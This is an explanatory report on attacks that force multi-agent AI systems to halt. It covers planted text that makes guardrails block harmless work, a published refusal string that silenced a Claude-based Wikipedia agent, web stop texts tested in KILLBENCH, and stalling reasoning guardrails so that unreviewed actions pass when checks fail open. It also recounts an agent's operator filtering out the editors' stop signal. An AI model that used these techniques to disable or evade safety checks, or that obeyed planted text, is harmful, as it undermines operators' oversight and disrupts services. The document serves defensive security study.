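# Deliberately tripping circuit breakers as an attack on multi-agent AI systems

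## What is a circuit breaker for AI agents, and how can tripping one be an attack?

A circuit breaker for AI agents is an automatic rule that stops, isolates or slows agents when a measured quantity passes a set limit. The name comes from the switch that cuts the current in an overloaded electrical circuit. Stock exchanges borrowed the term for rules that pause trading after a steep fall in prices, and software engineers use it for code that stops one program from calling another that keeps failing. Researchers now propose the same kind of rule for groups of AI agents, which can act faster than a person can watch. An attacker who can trip the breaker can make the system stop itself.

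An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as calling other software, reading web pages and spending money, as well as writing text. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that divide up a job. For example, an online shop might run on four agents. The order agent takes orders, the stock agent checks the warehouse and decides what to reorder, the payment agent pays suppliers, and the service agent answers customers. They send each other messages, and none of them can do much alone. The payment agent won't pay an invoice until the stock agent confirms the delivery, and the service agent can't tell a customer where a parcel is unless the order agent replies.

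Suppose the payment agent misreads an invoice and starts paying the same bill over and over. The reason to have a breaker is that it could cut the agent off within seconds, while a member of staff might take an hour to notice.

### The parts of a breaker

Every breaker has a trigger signal (the quantity it measures), a threshold (the value at which it trips), a response, and a reset that returns the agent to normal work. In the shop, the breaker might trip at forty payments per minute and stop all payments until a person reads the log and switches the agent back on. This kind of stop is called a halt. Milder responses include a throttle, which limits how fast an agent may act or how much it may spend, and a quarantine, which cuts one agent off from its tools and the other agents while somebody examines it.

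Error rates, spending and complaints from other agents can all serve as trigger signals. So can the verdicts of a guardrail, a program that checks what an agent is about to do. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, describe how a guardrail built on a language model works. It reads the proposed action together with the conversation and whatever the agent has fetched from outside, then returns "allow" or "block". The agent waits for that answer before every action, and on a "block" it halts or makes a new plan. (Someone also has to decide what happens when no answer comes: a fail-open system lets the action through, a fail-closed one doesn't.)

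Most of the detail about how circuit breakers work comes from distributed software, where programs on different machines call one another and any call can fail. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, places the breaker between the caller and the service and gives it three states. The names follow the electrical switch, so "closed" is the working state. While the breaker is closed, requests go through and a counter records recent failures. The counter resets at regular intervals so that occasional errors don't add up and trip the breaker. If the failures within an interval pass a threshold, the breaker opens. Every request then fails immediately without reaching the service, and a timer starts. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a limited number of trial requests through. If they all succeed, the breaker closes, but if any fails, it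 reopens and the timer restarts.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, illustrates the cycle with an example similar to the shop, in which an order service calls a payment service. After too many time-outs, the order service's payment calls fail immediately, while the breaker keeps testing the payment service until a call succeeds.

Because of the half-open rule, it can take fewer bad requests to hold a breaker open than to open it. Say the shop's breaker opens at the fiftieth failed order in ten minutes, and twenty orders fail in an ordinary ten minutes, so the attacker has to add thirty. The breaker then waits a quarter of an hour and admits five trial orders, and a single bad one keeps it open for another quarter of an hour. If the attacker is sending 30% of the orders arriving then, the chance that at least one of the five is the attacker's is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. These numbers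 are invented, but the difference between opening the breaker and holding it open follows from the rules. Microsoft also suggests lengthening the timer when a fault persists, from a few seconds at first to a few minutes. That is sensible when a machine has really broken, but during an attack it means each further bad request causes a longer outage.

In 2024, Zou and colleagues used the name "circuit breakers" for something different, a method of training a single model so that its internal processing breaks off when it heads towards harmful output.

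### Breakers for whole populations of agents

In December 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind extended the idea from single services to whole economies of agents. Their paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) might first arise from many narrower agents trading tasks and skills, with no single model able to do everything. They propose that such agents work inside a controlled market, and they list circuit breakers among more than two dozen safeguards for it.

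The proposed breakers would monitor for signs of runaway activity: a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, or a burst of new tools appearing in the network. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit request rates for particular fast-moving agents or for one sub-market. The strongest would pause all non-essential agent activity across the system. A halt would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation would resume only after the anomaly had been classified and, where necessary, brought under control. A companion measure would quarantine agents and cap their resources when they start creating new agents too quickly or when their success on benchmark tasks suddenly jumps.

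Tomašev and colleagues offer a design sketch, with no threshold values or trials, and describe many of their measures as not yet fully developed. Still, the sketch is specific enough to examine from an attacker's point of view, starting with the reset. Microsoft's breaker tries to close again when a timer runs out, whereas this one waits for analysts to investigate, so a confusing anomaly would presumably cause a longer outage than a plain one. Tomašev and colleagues do ask for safe ways to resume after an unwarranted interruption, but by then the outage has already caused harm.

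The paper predicts that advanced agents will try to avoid the breaker by keeping their activity just below any fixed threshold, so it recommends trigger conditions that change and that market participants can't see. Secrecy does less against an attacker who wants to trip the breaker, because they can overshoot the threshold without knowing roughly where it is. The paper comes closest to this problem when it warns that whoever captured the market's central safety infrastructure might disable it or, at worst, turn it into a weapon, but an attacker can trip a breaker from outside without capturing that infrastructure.

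*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a 2026 proposal for governing economies of agents, describes a circuit breaker that monitors how often an agent still refuses bad requests after many rounds of pressure. When the refusal rate falls to a critical zone, the breaker freezes the agent and passes the case to a review body. The aim is reasonable, since an agent that has stopped refusing is dangerous. But the pressure comes from whoever is talking to the agent, so under this design a hostile stranger with enough patience could directly lower the refusal rate that the breaker monitors.

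### Faking the danger and causing it

A forced trip is one that an adversary deliberately causes. This can happen in two ways, which require different defences.

The attacker can fake the danger signal. For example, a line of text in a customer's message could lead the shop's guardrail to classify an ordinary refund as fraud, or a hijacked stock agent could falsely report that the payment agent is misbehaving. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that this is feasible against the safety checks on single models. With access to the internals of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, they produced harmless-looking snippets of about thirty characters that made it reject over 97% of legitimate requests. These are false trips, so a detector that is harder to fool would help.

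An attacker can also create a real overload, for example by sending the order agent ten thousand junk orders. The agent's queue overflows, its error rate climbs, and the breaker opens. The breaker should open, because otherwise the overload might spread to the stock agent. A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent this, because the reading was correct. Microsoft's worked example follows the same sequence without an attacker. A web application uses a database with a fixed quota, and seasonal demand exceeds that quota. The breaker trips at the first "too many requests" reply and serves stored answers until the load falls. The database would send the same reply if the extra demand came from one hostile source.

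The same trick works on ordinary login pages. MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes an attacker who enters wrong passwords for somebody else's account until the system locks the owner out. MITRE rates the likelihood of this attack as high and notes that the weakness is a feature meant to stop attacks. MITRE's *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism* covers the matching design flaw, a lockout so strict that attackers can trigger it too easily. The wrong passwords are real and the system counts them correctly, even though nobody is about to break into the account. Counting more accurately therefore wouldn't help the owner, but monitoring a signal more closely tied to break-ins might.

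Multi-agent systems give attackers additional ways to cause the condition that a breaker measures. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tests an attack on shopping agents in which hostile websites invent a verification step that makes two agents keep handing the task back to each other. The loop uses up the system's step limit, and the run ends in an error. This isn't quite a forced trip, because the run crashes instead of halting in an orderly way, but a breaker that watched for runaway delegation would have detected the loop.

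*SkyChain Intelligence* (2026), which concerns networks of low-flying aircraft that share computing work, considers an attacker who floods a busy, well-regarded aircraft with fake requests. Its neighbours measure the growing delay and send their work elsewhere. *SkyChain Intelligence* presents this as resilience, which it is for the network as a whole. But if the attacker was targeting that one aircraft, the neighbours complete the attack by no longer sending it work.

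Standard testing reveals little about either route. Designers normally measure a breaker's false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that trip it, on ordinary traffic. But an attacker who fakes the signal picks inputs that fool the check, even if they rarely occur by chance. If an attacker causes the actual condition, the resulting trips are correct, so they don't count as false positives. A more useful measure is what an attacker must spend or control to force a trip, which was thirty bad orders in the shop example.

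### What an attacker gains, and who would want it

The simplest benefit to the attacker is disrupted service. While the payment agent is halted, suppliers go unpaid, and the attacker can cause this without breaking into anything.

A stoppage can also spread, so one trip can stop many agents. In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe systems where a manager agent hands out tasks and the others wait for it. They argue that an attack that stalls the manager can reduce the whole network's throughput to zero. Shared components have a similar effect. Microsoft warns that a single breaker covering several independent parts of a database may block access to healthy parts when one is failing. Zhou and colleagues found that one poisoned document could tie up a guardrail shared by several agents, leaving the others waiting.

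The slowest gain for an attacker is a weaker breaker. If the shop's payments stop every other afternoon for no apparent reason, the operator will be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the breaker off. An attacker who wanted to steal money could force trips for weeks to bring this about, then attempt the theft once the protection was weaker or gone.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes another risk. Some systems switch to a spare tool when a breaker cuts off the usual one. If an attacker controls the spare, tripping the breaker sends work to the attacker instead of stopping it. The entry doesn't report an experiment, but it is one of the few places in the literature on agents where the breaker itself appears as a route of attack.

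An outsider could attempt this attack using only the shop's public order form, by sending junk orders or hostile text. A commercial rival has the clearest motive, because an hour's halt on the busiest shopping day of the year sends customers elsewhere. An extortionist could threaten to cause the same halt. An attacker who has compromised an agent inside the system is better placed than an outsider, because other agents read that agent's messages and a breaker may count its reports as evidence. Zhang, Xiong and Mao list control of one agent as a realistic route to an attack, along with software flaws, phishing that tricks users into installing tampered prompt templates, and insiders at a company that trains or fine-tunes the model.

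Few studies directly examine attacks on population-level breakers. The *From Thinker to Society* survey recommends dynamic circuit breakers to stop harmful messages spreading between agents but doesn't treat the breakers as targets, and *Distributional AGI Safety* takes much the same view. Most of the experimental evidence concerns guardrails that check one agent's actions one at a time, and much of the rest comes from stock markets, distributed computing and industrial alarm systems. Guardrail experiments can show how easily an attacker can cause a single false "block", but not how many such blocks, over what period and from how many agents, would halt a population, because that depends on a threshold that somebody still has to choose.

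## Can text from outside make an agent's safety check stop it?

An outsider can get an agent blocked without access to the agent or its guardrail, because both read text that other people write. The shop's service agent reads customers' messages, and other agents read web pages, code files, support tickets and shared wikis. The guardrail has to read this material because it can't judge a refund without seeing the customer's request. If someone adds dangerous-looking text to the material, the guardrail may block harmless work.

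Planting text to make a safety check stop an agent is the reverse of prompt injection, the better-known attack in which planted text persuades an agent to do something harmful. Defenders usually test for prompt injection by counting the harmful actions that get past the safety check, so this count doesn't reveal attacks meant to trigger it.

### Fooling the safety check

Zhang and colleagues seem to have been the first to state the idea, in a paper from October 2024, revised in April 2025. They took harmless requests from public collections of general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading exercises, and measured how many the safety check refused after an attacker interfered. They tested three generations of Llama Guard, the open chat model Vicuna, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

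They considered four levels of access:

- **White-box insertion:** the attacker can add text to a user's requests and has a copy of the safety model to experiment on.
- **Black-box insertion:** the attacker can add text but sees only the model's replies.
- **Poisoned fine-tuning:** the attacker slips bad examples into the data that somebody uses to train the model further.
- **Poisoned fine-tuning with a trigger:** the bad examples teach the model to refuse whenever a chosen phrase appears, and the attacker also adds that phrase to requests.

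The 97% block rate on Llama Guard 3 came from white-box access, which anyone can get by downloading the model. With black-box access, the attack still got 85% of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3 when the text came at the end of the request, but only 53% on GPT-3.5 and under 16% on GPT-4o. Text that worked on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o less than 1% of the time.

The paper's other headline result is that GPT-3.5 refused 78% of requests after fine-tuning on twenty poisoned examples, when each request also contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, it refused 57%. GPT-4o refused only 12.5% even with the phrase. To achieve the 78% rate, an attacker needs access to both the training data and the user's requests, which makes this an insider's attack.

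Zhang and colleagues suggest GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons step by step, but they didn't test that explanation, and GPT-4o isn't one of the models OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Meanwhile, the specialised guardrails got worse at resisting it. When the added text was inserted at a random place in the request, the white-box attack caused the first Llama Guard to block 54% of requests and the third to block 84%.

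The random-position results are probably the best guide to agents, because someone who posts a message or edits a web page can't control exactly where the text goes. Zhang and colleagues mostly imagined an attacker who has that control through tampering with a template on the user's computer. Black-box text at a random position made Llama Guard 3 block 51% of requests. The rate may be lower for agents, because the attack worked best on short requests and a guardrail often reads a long record of an agent's work.

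If a breaker counts blocks, these percentages determine how many messages an attacker needs to trip it. Suppose the shop quarantines its service agent after five blocks in an hour, a threshold invented for this example. If each hostile message has a 51% chance of causing a block, the attacker needs about ten messages. If the guardrail resists as well as GPT-4o did, at 12%, the attacker needs about forty-two. Finding text that works takes many trial queries beforehand, but one person could then send either number of messages through a contact form.

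Zhang and colleagues tried two defences, and neither worked well. One randomly altered parts of each request to disrupt the attacker's text, and the other added protective text. Both made the attack less successful, but in some cases the guardrail then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones. They also recommend ordinary security measures: protecting the user's software, watching for phishing, and having a person check the whole chain when many requests start to fail.

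No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests on the guardrails of 2025 and 2026. Zhou and colleagues attacked eight models serving as guardrails in 2026, but by stalling them rather than fooling them. The 97% figure describes one open classifier from 2024 and may not hold for current commercial guardrails, but there is also no good evidence that current guardrails are safe from the attack.

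### Planting the text where the model will find it

The attacker in those experiments had some access to the user's requests. The attack in *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need that access. It targets systems that answer a question by searching a collection of documents and passing the best matches to a language model. The attacker can add documents to the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia or publishing a blog post, but can't see the rest of the collection or query the model.

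A planted document must match the user's question well enough for the search to return it, and then trigger the model's trained refusal of dangerous requests. The researchers removed every question that the system already failed to answer, so any later refusal would be due to the planted text.

With one planted document per question, GPT-4 failed to answer 79% of the questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several documents, and about 25% of the questions in each of two other sets. GPT-3.5 failed on 95% of the HotpotQA questions and on 69% and 45% of the questions in the other two sets. On one of those two sets, the search nearly always returned the planted document but GPT-4 usually answered anyway, so its lower failure rate there was due to the model rather than the search.

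The attacker needs to plant only a small number of documents relative to the size of the collection. For HotpotQA, it was 4,232 among 5.2 million, or about 0.08%. But the attacker also has to predict what people will ask. With a copy of the search model, Suo and colleagues could make one document cover several similar questions, although the search then missed it more often. They also count an attack as successful when the model only says it does not know the answer. Some of the successes may therefore be confusion rather than safety refusals. The difference doesn't matter to the user, but a breaker that counts only refusals would not count those replies.

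### A published string that stopped Claude

For a while, attackers could stop Anthropic's Claude models with a string that Anthropic had published, so they didn't need to find their own. Starting with the Claude 4 models, safety classifiers can cut off a reply while Claude is still producing it. Developers need to test how their software handles an interrupted reply, but writing a prompt objectionable enough to cause one is awkward and unreliable. An earlier version of Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* therefore provided a fixed test string that triggered a refusal.

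The models were vulnerable because they reacted to the string wherever it appeared. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists the places where an attacker could leave it: form fields, documents an agent might retrieve, tool logs and other tool output, and shared chats. He calls this an integration risk rather than a flaw in Claude, because the fault lay in adding untrusted text to the prompt unfiltered. That seems a little generous, since much of an agent's job is to read text from strangers, and a model that stops at a code from any source makes all such reading risky.

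The best-documented case comes from Wikipedia. In March 2026 volunteer editors noticed that an account called TomWikiAssist was writing articles with AI, and the account confirmed that it was an agent built on Claude. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor then posted the string as a known countermeasure, the agent fell silent, and another editor blocked the account. Somebody tried the string again about a week later, but it had no effect. An editor who searched the public record of the agent's code found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) also describes the attempt to stop the agent with text on its talk page, where editors leave messages for an account.

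*The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post published under the agent's name, clawtom, gives the operator's side. It is self-reported, and no outside source confirms the details of the repair. In this account, the agent fetched its talk page on every scheduled run, and each session ended with no error message. The logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving. The agent and its operator therefore removed the Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept ending, and they took twelve hours to find the cause.

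If the account is right, the misleading log entries did as much damage as the stoppage. An operator who sees an agent repeatedly flagged for violations will naturally investigate the agent. A circuit breaker acting on the same records would presumably quarantine it, and the staff reviewing the case would start by examining the agent instead of the outside text that triggered the flags.

### Why the stoppage persisted

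Removing the Wikipedia task probably failed because the string was already in the agent's stored history. A language model doesn't remember earlier exchanges, so the surrounding software records the conversation and resends it with every new request. Once the string was in that record, every later request contained it, even if the new task had nothing to do with Wikipedia. Anthropic had warned developers that refusals would continue unless they removed or changed the refused turn. According to clawtom, the operator had to filter new text and clear the old history before the agent worked again.

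When the shop's guardrail judges each message separately, the attacker needs about ten messages to produce five blocks. If the history keeps the first message that triggers a block, the next four requests can fail without any further effort by the attacker, so one message might be enough to trip the breaker.

A contaminated history also interferes with the usual way of closing a breaker. If the trial requests in the half-open state include that history, they fail and the breaker opens again. The outage then continues after the attacker has left, until someone cleans the history before resetting the breaker.

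Filters can miss the string. A log on Traces, a site with records of AI coding sessions, describes an agent program that replaced it in the user's current prompt but not in earlier messages. The log contains an AI's reading of the code, so it is weak evidence about that program, but the mistake is easy to make.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer works. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* doesn't list a test string, but it still tells developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, because ordinary classifier refusals persist in the same way. The patch removed a trigger that worked every time and took no effort to find. Text that merely resembles a policy violation can still set off a classifier, though less predictably, and then stay in the history.

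Anthropic now also advises retrying a refused request on a different Claude model, because the same model will usually refuse again. This should shorten many outages, though the second model receives the same hostile text unless somebody removes it. The current page also warns that software that monitors only error rates won't notice refusals, because a refusal arrives as a successful response with a field that gives the reason for stopping. An operator's agents can therefore stop working without the breaker registering a fault. Counting refusals separately fixes this, but it also gives anyone who can provoke refusals a way to trip the breaker.

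### Stopping the inspector

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wants an outage. But sometimes the agent that stops is a safety check, and the attacker may hope that the work continues without it.

In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik describes an automated reviewer that reads a submitted document or piece of code and asks a language model which checks to run. If the submission contains a stop string, the model ends its reply before choosing any, so the reviewer runs no checks and collects no evidence. The record can still look like a normal completion. Similarly, Frichette says that on a service with many customers, a dishonest customer could plant the string in their own sessions to disable a bot that enforces the rules.

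*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware whose opening lines seem intended for AI scanners and do nothing when the program runs. If a poorly designed scanner feeds the start of a file straight to a language model, these lines can make the model refuse before it reaches the malicious code. Conventional methods, such as matching known patterns or observing what the program does, still work, so the trick threatens systems that rely on the language model first and treat a refusal as a pass.

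That makes it hard to avoid choosing between failing open and failing closed. If the shop lets an invoice through whenever the reviewer stops, a fraudster has a reason to stop the reviewer. If it holds the invoice, a rival can delay payments the same way. Olejnik recommends recording the result as incomplete, retrying with a method that doesn't use a language model, and separating cases so that one refusal can't suppress a whole batch. WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site, similarly concludes from another piece of malware that a missing answer should prompt further checks. This is better for the shop than either default, since the attacker neither gets the invoice through nor stops the other payments. But somebody has to maintain the second check, and an attacker can try to overload it too.

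### Stop signs for other people's agents

Some people planted the string for understandable reasons. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of his site and reported that Claude then ended conversations in which it read those pages. The Wikipedia editors used it to enforce their site's rules against an agent that had no approval to edit, and the agent publicly complained that this was targeted interference. The string would have been the same if a vandal had posted it.

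Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a web page could serve as a real emergency stop. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, which they updated in 2026, gives web agents 550 harmful instructions in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. A stop text appears on the second page each agent opens. The researchers compared four kinds of text: a direct order to stop, a legal notice, a string of characters optimised by computer, and a passage that an automated search selected because it led models to conclude that their task was illegitimate.

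They tested the texts on ordinary agents, agents that also view images, agents instructed in advance to ignore stop signals, and agents built on a model with its safety training removed. Some models refuse a harmful task before they ever reach the stop text, so the main score leaves those runs out:

conditional halt rate = runs halted on first reading the text ÷ runs not already refused

On average, the selected passage halted 47% of runs, the direct order 46%, the legal notice 23% and the optimised string 4%, but the rates varied widely. The selected passage halted 98% of runs by image-viewing agents on Grok-4.3. Across all four kinds of text, the average was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4.

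Lee and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same texts.

| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 78.7% |
| Direct order | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Selected passage | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The columns aren't quite comparable. The middle one averages three types of agent and counts runs that the model refused on its own as not halted, so it understates how well the texts work on an agent that reads them. For an ordinary GPT-5.2 agent, the direct order had a conditional halt rate of 97%. An agent may also leave a harmless task unfinished because the text confused it rather than made it stop. Still, when given the direct order, harmless agents finished only about one in a hundred of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. Lee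 and colleagues conclude that such a signal "stops whatever agent reads it".

Their method favours the stop texts in one respect, because every agent that hadn't already refused was certain to read the text, whereas on the open web an agent might skip the page or drop that part of it. The researchers also ran each combination only once, tested only web agents, and used a single model for the harmless tasks. So much harmless work was lost that repeating the runs probably wouldn't reverse the conclusion for GPT-5.2, but other models might behave differently.

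Whether text on a page stops an agent mostly doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, and a defender can't tell from the text who wrote it. A rival could stop the shop's stock agent by pasting the direct order into a supplier's public comment section, just as a site owner could use it to stop a scraper.

The signal may even stop harmless agents more often than harmful ones. An operator who expects it can filter the text or tell the agent to ignore it, as TomWikiAssist's operator apparently did between the two attempts. In KILLBENCH, an advance instruction to ignore stop signals cut the selected passage's halt rate on Grok-4.3 from 71% to 31%. Runs that the model had already refused weren't counted as halts. Spammers have good reason to take such precautions, while operators of harmless agents may not know they need to, and the signal would protect nobody if every operator took them.

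Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the text to sensitive places such as account settings and payment pages. That would spare agents that only read articles, but the shop's payment agent works on those pages, and an attacker would ignore the limit anyway. A text that halted only harmful tasks would be far better, since a rival would gain nothing by planting it near a harmless agent. The selected passage goes some way towards this, but it still reduced the number of tasks that harmless agents completed by almost three quarters. It also relies on the model to judge whether a task is harmful, and Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could corrupt that judgement.

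Their other proposal is an authenticated channel through which a website could state its rules for agents in a form that visitors can't forge. An agent could then ignore stop orders in comments and talk pages. Authentication would prove only that an order came from the site, and a hostile or hacked site could still issue one. A site's owner has a fair claim to turn an agent away from the site, but no obvious claim to end its work elsewhere. An agent could treat even a genuine stop order as applying only to that site, and keep the order out of the history it carries to other tasks. That would respect the owner's wishes without letting every website end the whole session.

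## What happens when an attacker stalls the safety check instead of fooling it?

If an agent must wait for a guardrail's verdict before every action, an attacker can stop the agent by delaying the verdict. In the shop, the payment agent can't pay an invoice until the guardrail returns "allow". If that takes twelve minutes instead of five seconds, the agent does nothing for twelve minutes, even when the verdict is correct. The attacker therefore doesn't need a false "block" like those Zhang and colleagues produced.

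A keyword filter is hard to stall because it takes about the same time on any text. A guardrail built on a reasoning model writes an analysis before its verdict, and the length of that analysis depends partly on the text it is checking, which can include text from strangers.

### Making the analysis longer

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou et al., June 2026) measures how far planted text can prolong a guardrail's analysis. The attacker can publish text that an agent may later read, but can't see the guardrail's instructions, change its settings or make the agent open a particular page. The researchers developed the text by automated search on TS-Guard-8B, an open guardrail model whose analysis they could read in full, then tested it on eight models, including TS-Guard-8B.

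The analysis was 13 to 63 times as long as the analysis of harmless text of the same length. The paper calls this an increase in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but the underlying counts are of characters. The ratio is a poor guide to how long an agent waits. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest ratio, with an analysis of about 77,000 characters. Qwen3.5-9B had a ratio of 26 in the same test but wrote about 522,000 characters, because it reasons at length even about harmless text.

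Six earlier methods of making language models produce long output lengthened the analysis by at most 20% when tested on one guardrail. Those methods mostly distract a model with unrelated work, which a guardrail tends to ignore. In the tests on coding agents, each extra version of the new text cost the attacker about 46 cents to generate, or 7 cents with a simpler search. The commercial models in the main test were small (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash), so the results may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026.

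Planted text can also affect later sessions. On OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, text in a project's README file made the agent's reasoning about 26 times longer on average. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this would raise the time spent on safety checks for a typical task from about two minutes to nearly an hour. The file stays in the project, so the next session reads it too, even if another developer starts it. As with the refusal string, a reset wouldn't help until somebody removed the text.

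### One queue for several agents

When several agents share a guardrail, they can have to wait for an unrelated check to finish. Zhou and colleagues tested this with LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that can check each message before the next agent receives it. They ran 25 tasks in finance, healthcare, law, software and open-source intelligence.

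The longest single check lasted 730.8 seconds (just over twelve minutes), 148 times the normal duration. On average, checks took about ten times as long when the attacker planted text in a tool's output, eight times as long when the text was in a message between agents, and less than twice as long when it was in the user's own instruction. The effect also varied by field. Under attack, healthcare tasks used about twelve times as many tokens as normal, while legal tasks used only 1.3 times as many.

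In one arrangement, a supervisor agent handed work to four workers that shared a guardrail, which handled one check at a time. After one worker read the planted text, throughput fell by 23.3% and the other workers waited 113 to 146 seconds. These figures are presumably averages or come from shorter checks, because a worker stuck behind a full twelve-minute check would wait much longer.

The difference between average and extreme delays matters a lot for a shared guardrail. Suppose the shop's guardrail takes five seconds per check, or 720 checks an hour. If one check in a hundred takes 730 seconds, the average rises to 12.25 seconds and the guardrail can do only about 294 an hour. If that one check takes fifty seconds, which is closer to the average slowdown in the tests, it can still do about 660. A guardrail with spare capacity could therefore handle the typical attack, but one extreme delay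 in every hundred checks would more than halve its output.

The delay spread differently in the other arrangements. When one agent passed a document to three specialists at once, the document caused three long checks. When four agents worked in sequence, with a check between each pair, the delays added up.

An ordinary software breaker might widen the outage. If a breaker like Microsoft's stood in front of the stalled guardrail, the time-outs would open it. Every agent's request for a verdict would then fail, including requests from agents that never read the planted text. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from how those breakers work. The agents' next actions would depend on how the system treats a missing verdict.

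### What to do when no answer comes

Zhou and colleagues tested both ways of handling a missing verdict, failing open (allowing the action) and failing closed (blocking it), on a small shopping site they had built. An agent running on GPT-4o mini attempted ten tasks, such as searching for products, filling a basket and checking out. The guardrail was WebGuard, which is designed for web agents. In two of the conditions, each check had a thirty-second limit.

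| Condition | Tasks completed | Average guardrail time per step | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 5 |
| Attack, time-out then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, time-out then block | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

The timing figures look rough. Zhou and colleagues recorded five time-outs even in the condition without a limit, and the average time under time-out-then-block was well above thirty seconds. Retries might explain the high average, but they don't say.

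If a system fails open, actions proceed unreviewed when the safety check times out. On the checkout task, ten checks timed out over eleven steps, and the agent entered payment details and submitted the order without any safety check. An attacker could therefore plant stalling text alongside a prompt injection so that the harmful action goes through while the check is stalled. Zhou and colleagues report that the guardrail in their LangGraph test eventually passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. However, they give no count, and they present such a bypass as a plausible consequence of failing open rather than as a main finding.

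When a guardrail fails closed, it blocks any action it can't check in time, so an attacker who stalls it can cause an outage directly. Here, time-outs blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions, an average of 3.4 per task. If the shop's breaker counted each of these as a block, then at that rate it would pass its limit of five an hour and quarantine the service agent partway through its second task.

All ten tasks were harmless, so the number completed doesn't measure how many harmful actions the guardrail would have caught, and the six completed tasks aren't evidence that failing open works better. The planted text also led WebGuard to block some legitimate actions, and the time-outs let those actions through. The score therefore mostly reflects how much an agent gets done when its guardrail is often absent, and an agent with no guardrail might have scored just as well.

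Ten tasks are also too few to rank the policies. With 5 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The largest gap in the table, 6 against 3, could easily be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time if the two policies were equally good and the runs independent. The 34 blocked actions and the unreviewed payment are better evidence because they show directly what each policy does.

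Two widely used coding agents fail closed. Claude Code denies an action when the server's safety check gives no verdict, for example because it timed out, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the same rule for OpenAI's Codex.

Both products also have a breaker that counts denials. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's automatic reviewer, gives the limit as three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, within one turn. Codex reports time-outs separately from denials and tells the agent that a time-out doesn't prove an action unsafe. This distinction is sensible because three slow checks could otherwise trip the breaker without the reviewer judging any action dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar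 limit of three denials in a row or twenty in total. When the limit is reached, the program prompts a person or, in an unattended run, shuts down. If missing verdicts count towards that limit, three stalled checks could end an unattended run.

A system could ask a person after every time-out instead of choosing a default, but someone who approves nearly every request may not notice an unsafe one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably for safe actions.

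### Does every time limit lose?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under any fixed time-out policy, because proceeding without the check gives up safety and blocking gives up availability. They found that none of the three defences they examined solved the problem.

One defense is to filter out the planted text before the guardrail reads it, but a standard prompt-injection detector scored the text below 0.001, against 1.0 for classic injections, because it reads like ordinary prose. Capping the length of the analysis stops the runaway reasoning but leaves the guardrail without a verdict, so the system must decide whether to proceed without one, as it would after a time-out.

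The last idea was to use a more capable guardrail model. According to the paper, this makes things worse because such models follow the planted text more faithfully, but its results are mixed. On the shopping site, the attack slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6, but DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, by only 6.9. A stronger model isn't a reliable fix, but it may not be worse in general.

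The claim about time-outs is right for the action the attacker is targeting. If no verdict arrives, that action either goes ahead unreviewed or doesn't go ahead. But a time limit does help the other agents in the queue. Whichever default the system used, a thirty-second limit would cut their wait for one stalled check from twelve minutes to thirty seconds. A faster cut-off may be possible. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside a model and ended runaway reasoning in under four seconds. It was tested on ordinary models rather than guardrails, so the speed may differ.

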